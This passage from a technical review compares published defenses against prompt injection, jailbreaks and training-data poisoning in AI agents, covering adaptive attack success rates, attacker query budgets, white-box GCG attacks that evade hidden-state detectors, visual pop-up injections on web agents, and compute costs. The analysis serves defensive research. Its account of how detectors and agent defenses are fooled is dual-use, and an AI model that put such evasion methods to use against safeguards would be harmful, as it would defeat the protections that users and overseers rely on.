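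AttriGuard's 67.4% benign utility and 6.6% attack success under adaptive attacks come from different configurations. He and colleagues used the second level of rewriting for the fixed attacks and the stricter third level for the adaptive ones. The stricter level probably reduces benign utility only slightly.

The adaptive test did not include CaMeL, which tied with AttriGuard for the lowest attack success rate against the static attacks. An adaptive test of CaMeL would measure how often an attacker can find harmful actions that its security policy permits.

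AttriGuard's developers ran all these tests, using the same kind of search against every defense, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. Nasr and colleagues note that a defense's designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses. But designers also have the least to gain from finding them, so a team that set out to break AttriGuard might achieve an attack success rate above 6.6%.

### The attacker's budget

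In a study published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tried to break 12 defenses developed by others, including Spotlighting, StruQ, Circuit Breakers, Prompt Guard, DataSentinel and MELON. For each defense, they picked the method they thought most likely to succeed from automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient-based optimization and human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

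PIGuard did better than the other trained detectors, but 71% of attacks still succeeded against it. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know which defense was in place and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Human attackers were the most effective. In an online competition with more than 500 participants, they collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while automated search succeeded in 69%. The adaptive test of AttriGuard used only automated search, so it may underestimate what skilled people could do.

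Two adaptive tests of Meta SecAlign gave very different results. Nasr and colleagues raised attack success on AgentDojo from 2% to 96%, while He and colleagues measured 25%. Both teams used automated search, and He and colleagues adapted their program from the earlier study and gave it more information about the defense. The difference probably comes mostly from the budget and the choice of test cases. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, whereas He and colleagues stopped after 200 queries on each of 61 pairs, so a more persistent attacker might well exceed 25%.

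A simple model shows why the budget matters so much. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 87% after 200. A researcher could therefore report the same defense as fairly strong after ten attempts but would call it broken after 200.

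The query counts of successful attacks support this. On Gemini, the median successful attack on MELON took 10.5 queries, so a limit of ten would have reduced the attack success rate from 82% to 41%. For PromptArmor on Llama, the median was 65, so a limit of 50 would have reduced the rate from 41% to at most 20%.

Real attacks do not follow the formula exactly, because some pairs are much harder than others. If all 61 pairs had been equally difficult, the attack success rate against PromptArmor on Gemini would have risen from 29.5% after 200 queries to about 58% after 500. It rose to only 31.1%, one more success. This search program probably had little chance on most of the remaining pairs however long it ran, but a different method might succeed on them.

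Shi and colleagues, who developed PromptArmor, had reported a much better result from their own adaptive test. They used a program that evolves attack templates based on feedback, and selected the five best. With GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the filter, the templates evolved against PromptArmor succeeded in 0.34% of cases. They counted an attack as successful if any of the templates worked, which is a stricter test of the defense than averaging over the templates.

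The templates seem to have been weak. They succeeded in only 37% of cases when Shi and colleagues removed the defense, compared with 70% for templates evolved against the undefended agent. The search apparently avoided detection partly by producing less persuasive attacks. A template also has to work across many tasks, while the program used by He and colleagues could make 200 queries for a single known task. The 0.34% may therefore be a fair estimate for an attacker who sends the same text to thousands of inboxes. The 30% and 41% are more relevant to a finance director whose attackers know what the assistant does and can practice on a copy of it.

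### Jailbreak detectors against white-box attackers

GradSafe, the detector that compares a prompt's gradients with those of known unsafe prompts, also did badly when an attacker targeted it. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside three detectors that examine the protected model's hidden states (HiddenDetect, SaP and HSF) and their own detector, MTK. MTK stores harmless and harmful example prompts and tracks, layer by layer, how close a new prompt is to the harmless ones.

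They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of a sample of ordinary prompts, and then tested it on 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts. The attacker had white-box access to both the model and the detector, and optimized GCG attacks against both at once. An attack has to produce a harmful answer and also escape detection, so the overall success rate is

ASR × (1 − detection rate)

where the ASR is measured as if there were no detector. For GradSafe on Llama 2, the ASR was 57% and the detection rate 12%, which gives 50%.

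| Detector | Ordinary GCG attacks detected (Llama 2) | Adaptive attacks detected (Llama 2) | Adaptive attacks successful and undetected (Llama 2) | Adaptive attacks successful and undetected (Vicuna) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% | 13% |

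On Vicuna, none of the first four detectors caught any adaptive attacks. GradSafe was unreliable on that model even against fixed attacks. Across ten kinds of jailbreak, its average AUC was 0.81 on Llama 2 but only 0.38 on Vicuna, which means it usually scored harmless prompts as more suspicious than attacks. This fits the earlier finding that GradSafe depends on the safety training of the model whose gradients it uses.

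MTK's lead is probably smaller than the table suggests. MTK ranks stored examples by distance, and ranks change in jumps, so GCG has no gradient to follow. The attacker had to optimize a substitute for MTK's score but could attack the other detectors more directly. A search that uses MTK's verdicts as feedback would be a harder test, especially since Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable.

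The 17% also understates MTK's worst result, because another substitute score gave an overall attack success rate of 19%. Zhang and colleagues chose the attack for the table by how well one substitute score worked before detection.

Some harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. GradSafe wrongly flagged 9% of these, HSF 32% and MTK 2%. MTK had an advantage, because 200 of its stored harmless examples came from the same benchmark as the test prompts. With similar examples, GradSafe's false positive rate fell only to 8%, and its detection rate fell from 71% to 67%.

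### Web agents

Attacks on web agents can appear in images on the screen as well as in text. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested two types of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also receives a list of the page's elements, such as buttons and links. They built 180 pages with deceptive pop-ups for each type and ran each page three times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed a harmful step, such as typing into a fake sign-in page, before the defense intervened. The adaptive attacker knew how the defense worked but had at most ten attempts per page.

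The table shows the three defenses that made a substantial difference against fixed attacks on at least one type of agent. It also includes a more typical defense, the trained detector WARD-2B.

| Defense | Screenshots and elements, fixed | Screenshots and elements, adaptive | Screenshots only, fixed | Screenshots only, adaptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 89.3% | | 92.0% | |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
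| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded 92% of the time on both types of agent, averaged over all the defenses. For most defenses, adaptation added little, because the undefended agents already failed about 90% of the time and most of the defenses hardly reduced this even against fixed pages. SnapGuard is the clearest example of a defense that failed once the attacker adapted. Its good initial result was partly an accident, because most of its alarms came from an image complexity test that the plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger.

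None of these defenses reruns the agent to find the cause of an action. DeAction comes closest in purpose, since it uses a guard model to judge whether each action fits the user's task. For the agent that receives page elements, adaptive attacks succeeded least often against DeAction, but it also interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs, while the trained detectors interrupted none.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. Attack success fell to zero, but the detector then flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1%. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The zero is also a static result because it was measured on the same fixed pages, and an attacker could adapt again to the retrained detector.

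Attackers may not need access to the agent they are targeting. Pages optimized against one model worked on two others 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of agent. These tests all used the same defense, however, so keeping the defense secret might still make an attack harder.

### Why the threats need separate scales

AttriGuard's 6.6% and MTK's 17% can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The first is the share of injections that led an agent to carry out an attacker's goal, and the second is the share of jailbreaks that produced forbidden text without setting off a detector. MTK would probably miss an email that redirects a summary to a stranger, and AttriGuard would let through an employee's request for a phishing email.

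The attackers also have different kinds of budget. Someone writing a jailbreak sees every answer and can revise the prompt immediately. Someone who sends an injected email usually sees nothing unless the attack works. A supplier who poisons training data must choose the planted conversations before the company trains its model, and testing a new version means training another model. Poisoning is most naturally budgeted by the number of planted examples, which is what deep partition aggregation limits. There is no obvious way to convert 200 queries into a number of training examples.

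Poisoning defenses often do not produce an attack success rate. RepT's score of 1.0, for example, measures only how well it ranked the planted examples. To compare it with another poisoning defense on attack success, a developer would have to delete the examples each one selects, retrain the model and measure how often the trigger still works. The result would also depend on how many examples the developer deleted.

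Giving the email assistant a single score would require deciding how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do. A company whose employees are the only users might worry little about jailbreaks and a lot about injected emails. The priorities would be reversed for a public chatbot that reads no outside text, so the same defenses would get a different score.

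## What each defense costs and how it scales

A defense that stops most attacks may still be too slow or too expensive to run on every email. In their survey of jailbreak defenses, Wang, Ji and colleagues measure how much each defense increases average response time and peak GPU memory. The delay affects the person waiting for a summary, and the memory determines how much hardware the company needs. Both measurements depend on the machines and models tested, so it helps to first count the computation each defense requires.

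### Work per request

The table below counts the tokens that models read or write because of each defense, for a single prompt and for an agent task. The single prompt has 2,000 tokens and its answer has 200, so the model processes 2,200 tokens without a defense. In the agent task, the model starts with a 2,000-token prompt, makes ten tool calls of 50 tokens each, receives 450 tokens from each call and then writes a 200-token answer. Without a defense, it processes 50,200 tokens, because each of its 11 runs rereads the whole history.

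Voting uses *N* = 10 copies, and erase-and-check covers suffixes of up to *d* = 20 tokens. The classifier and erase-and-check examine each new text once, while voting and gradient scoring repeat at every run. Researchers designed voting, erase-and-check and gradient scoring for single prompts, so their agent figures are hypothetical. Leave-one-out divides the single prompt into 20 passages. In the agent task, it follows CausalArmor and removes the user's request and each earlier tool result in turn. Every tool call counts as privileged.

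| Defense | Added work | Single prompt | Agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 1 small-model pass per new text | 1 pass, 2,000 tokens | 11 passes, 6,500 tokens |
| Voting | *N* full generations instead of 1 | 9 more runs, 20,000 tokens | 99 more runs, 452,000 tokens |
| Erase-and-check | *d* + 1 filter calls per new text | 21 calls, 42,000 tokens | 231 calls, 134,000 tokens |
| Gradient scores | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per run | Equivalent to reading 4,000–6,000 tokens | Equivalent to reading 99,000–149,000 tokens |
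| Leave-one-out | 1 scoring pass per removed part, plus 1 for the whole | 21 passes, 44,000 tokens | 63 passes, 296,000 tokens |
| AttriGuard | 1 replay per tool call, plus 2 rewriting calls per new result | None | 10 replays and 18 rewriting calls, 59,000 tokens |

The AttriGuard row leaves out the judge, which runs for only some calls. AttriGuard also saves work by rewriting only the newest tool result before each call. Rewriting the whole history each time would take 45 rewrites in this example instead of nine.

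These tokens take different amounts of computation, because computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of weights in the model that processes them. If the protected model has 70 billion weights and the filter has 7 billion, the 42,000 tokens of erase-and-check take as much computation as 4,200 tokens in the protected model. With a filter as small as Prompt Guard, they take as much as about 50.

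Writing also takes longer than reading, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. The leave-one-out passes only score existing text, and a server can run them in parallel. In this example, AttriGuard's rewriting calls write about 8,100 tokens if rewriting doesn't change the text's length, while the agent writes 700. So the rewriting probably causes much of the delay, although the replays account for most of the tokens.

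A server can skip some of the prompt processing by keeping the key-value cache from earlier runs. This works well for erase-and-check with a filter that processes text from left to right, because every shortened text is the beginning of the original. AttriGuard's rewritten history only grows at the end, so its replays can reuse the cache too. Leave-one-out benefits less because removing an early passage changes everything the model computes for the text after it.

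### How the work grows

Doubling the single prompt to 4,000 tokens roughly doubles the work of a classifier, a vote or a gradient score. Leave-one-out needs nearly four times as much if the passages stay the same size, because it makes twice as many passes and each is about twice as long. Scoring every token separately, even in the shorter prompt, would take about 4.4 million tokens. Gradient scoring is limited by memory, because the software must keep the intermediate values of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

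AttriGuard's token use grows at about the same rate as the agent's own. When a task goes from ten tool calls to 20, both roughly triple, while leave-one-out's token use rises about sixfold. Kim and colleagues limit this growth by checking only privileged calls. If only the last of the ten calls is privileged, the check adds 68,000 tokens instead of 296,000. They also score all the leave-one-out versions in one batch, so extra tool results add little delay until the batch no longer fits in GPU memory.

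More tools make every run longer, because the prompt has to describe them. Fifty tools with 100-token descriptions would add 55,000 tokens to the undefended agent task and another 50,000 to AttriGuard's replays. People also have to decide which tools CausalArmor treats as privileged and write CaMeL's policy rules for what each tool may do with the user's data.

The compute needed for voting and replays grows in proportion to the size of the protected model. A separate classifier, or the smaller model that computes CausalArmor's scores, uses the same amount of compute regardless of that size, so its share of the total falls as the protected model gets larger.

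### Times measured under attack

He and colleagues timed the defenses on AgentDojo while the agent was under attack from messages made to look like they came from the user, which also listed the available tools. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column is the average time divided by the share of user tasks completed.

| Defense | Seconds per task | Agent's input tokens | User tasks completed | Seconds per completed task |
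|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11.5 | 11,924 | 33% | 35 |
| PIGuard | 6.7 | 4,088 | 11% | 61 |
| MELON | 16.6 | 11,187 | 22% | 75 |
| PromptArmor | 21.1 | 6,441 | 50% | 42 |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 | 12,804 | 53% | 61 |
| IPIGuard | 102.9 | 43,862 | 60% | 173 |
| CaMeL | 165.5 | 126,572 | 42% | 392 |

PIGuard appears to make the agent faster because it removes text, so the agent has less to read and often too little to finish the task. The undefended agent also spends time carrying out the attacker's instructions. Per completed task, PIGuard takes as long as AttriGuard, and PromptArmor is the fastest defense in the table.

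The token counts cover only the agent's own model. They exclude the language models that PromptArmor uses to filter text and AttriGuard uses to rewrite it, although the times include both. A budget based on these counts would be too low.

AttriGuard's replay should roughly double the agent's token use, and on Llama 3.3 70B it did, from 22,770 to 45,419. On Gemini, token use rose by only 7%. He and colleagues explain that the undefended Gemini agent spent many tokens on the attackers' tasks, which AttriGuard blocked. PromptArmor's token count supports this explanation, because its agent reads cleaned text without a replay and used almost exactly half as many tokens as AttriGuard's. The table's slowdown factor of 2.8 for AttriGuard would therefore probably be higher if the undefended agent were not under attack.

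In tests by He et al., CaMeL took 14 times as long as no defense on Gemini and 7 times as long on Llama, while IPIGuard took 9 times as long on Gemini and 4 times as long on Llama. They overstate these results when they describe both defenses as one to two orders of magnitude slower than no defense.

### Cleaning text only when the margin is crossed

Most emails contain no attack, so the delay on harmless tasks matters more to users. Kim and colleagues measured this delay for CausalArmor, which cleans a tool result only when the result crosses the defense's margin. The table gives the time for harmless tasks relative to an undefended agent. The DRIFT defense makes a plan from the user's request, enforces the plan at each step and cleans every tool result.

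| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| CausalArmor | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| PromptArmor | 2.44 | 2.20 | 1.78 |
| DRIFT | 4.67 | 5.43 | 5.82 |

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, CausalArmor made harmless tasks take 30% longer, while PromptArmor, which checks every result, made them take 144% longer. Under three kinds of attack, CausalArmor took 1.78 to 1.96 times as long as the undefended agent, because it had to clean more text and run the agent again.

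The average delay that CausalArmor adds to a privileged call is approximately

*S* + *fC*

where *S* is the scoring time, *C* is the time to clean the text and choose a new action, and *f* is the share of privileged calls that cross the margin. If *f* is close to 1, the scoring is an extra expense on top of constant cleaning. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the cost can approach that of constant cleaning when many steps trigger it. Harmless values that the agent has to look up, such as account numbers, can also trigger cleaning, so the saving may be much smaller for an assistant that often needs them.

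The low delay also requires enough hardware to run the scoring model, which has 12 billion parameters in the main tests and takes up about 24 gigabytes of GPU memory at the usual precision. Kim and colleagues ran their experiments on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. A company that rents its agent's model would have to run the smaller scoring model itself or find a provider that returns the probabilities the defense needs.

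Relative times from different papers are hard to compare. In He and colleagues' tests under attack, runs with PIGuard took 0.58 times as long as runs with no defense. Kim and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.28 on the same Gemini model with a very similar attack. The agent completed few tasks in both experiments, so the difference probably comes from the hardware or from what the software does after PIGuard flags a text.

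### Sampling for a certificate

Wang, Jin and colleagues estimate that CluCERT, with 1,000 altered copies of each input, is about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoised smoothing. Most of the speedup comes from using a synonym dictionary and stored word vectors, instead of a language model, to choose replacement words.

The model must still classify the copies that remain after CluCERT groups them by meaning. If most remain, the model would have to read close to two million tokens for a 2,000-token prompt. CluCERT shortens the input first, so each copy takes less compute to classify, but it must query a language model several times to decide which words matter. The published algorithm also draws one sample to choose the answer and another to certify it. A company could use fewer copies in live service and certify only a selection of inputs offline, but the other inputs would have no certificate.

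### Costs paid once

A developer usually has to train a detector only once, and the same detector can protect several models. The developer may have to retrain it when attackers change their style, but not when switching models. Fine-tuning with StruQ or SecAlign adds no extra model runs to a request, but the developer must repeat it for each new model.

One-time computation, such as fine-tuning, lowers the total only after it has saved an equal amount on individual requests. Suppose fine-tuning takes as much computation as processing 5 billion tokens and replaces AttriGuard's 59,000 extra tokens per task. If every token takes the same amount of computation, fine-tuning uses less in total after about 85,000 tasks. A firm with a thousand employees who each give the assistant ten tasks a day would reach that number in nine days. At the same rate per employee, a firm with 20 employees would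 need more than a year, and it might have changed models by then.

Training-data attribution also requires a lot of initial computation, because the developer has to compute a gradient for every training example. After storing these gradients, the developer can trace another bad output by computing one new gradient and comparing it with the stored ones. The work grows in proportion to the number of examples and roughly in proportion to model size. Retraining the model makes the stored gradients out of date.

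Kachler and colleagues also timed the methods they used to search for hidden toxic examples. Their own method, Influcoder, trains a small model to reproduce the rankings that gradients would give. The table shows each method's time projected to a million examples on the same hardware.

| Method | Time for 10,000 examples | Projected time for a million |
|---|---:|---:|
| LESS | 80 minutes | 5.6 days |
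| Simple gradient similarity | 23 minutes | 1.6 days |
| Representation similarity | 3.8 minutes | 6.4 hours |
| Influcoder | 2.1 minutes | 3.5 hours |

Influcoder ranked the toxic examples almost as well as LESS, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.65, but needed about four minutes of setup. Including setup, it becomes faster overall than LESS after about 530 examples and faster than simple gradient similarity after about 2,000. The smallest version stores 512 numbers per example regardless of the target model's size, so a million examples would take about two gigabytes.

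Kachler and colleagues warn that Influcoder's accuracy drops sharply on data unlike its setup examples. This is a serious drawback for finding poisoned data, because the developer doesn't know what the planted conversations look like. Computing gradients is slower but doesn't depend on setup examples. None of these times includes retraining the model afterwards.

Deep partition aggregation adds computation mainly in live use, because every classifier has to run on every request. Training 50 classifiers, each on a fiftieth of the data, takes about as much computation as training one on all of it.

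### Failed tasks and access to the model

A wrongly blocked task can waste more time than the defense's own computation. If a person needs five minutes to redo a task that the agent failed to complete, the 21 seconds per task that AttriGuard added on Gemini would waste as much time as making an additional 7% of tasks fail. PIGuard's classifier runs quickly, but its loss of 21 of the 92 harmless tasks would add an average of 68 seconds per task. For PromptArmor, the average would be about 10 seconds.

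If each legitimate call has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, a task with ten calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 18 calls has about a 17% chance. With Llama, He et al. observed benign utility fall by roughly 20% on AgentDojo's travel tasks, some of which needed up to 18 calls. They attribute the drop to Llama behaving less consistently over long tasks, so that harmless calls differed more often between the original run and the replay.

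Defenses that depend on other models also need maintenance. He et al. note that updating the language model that rewrites text could change AttriGuard's behavior. Kim et al. recommend periodically retesting CausalArmor's scoring and cleaning models. They also note that hiding the agent's earlier reasoning after an alarm can make faults harder to investigate.

For a company that rents its model, the need for white-box access may be a bigger drawback than any of those above. Token Highlighter adds little computation, but using it to protect the agent itself would mean switching to a model whose weights the company can run. An undefended agent using Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks in tests by Kim and colleagues. The open Llama 3.3 70B completed 60% of nearly the same tasks in tests by He and colleagues. Newer open models may have narrowed this gap, but a company should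 compare models on its own tasks before switching to get access to gradients.
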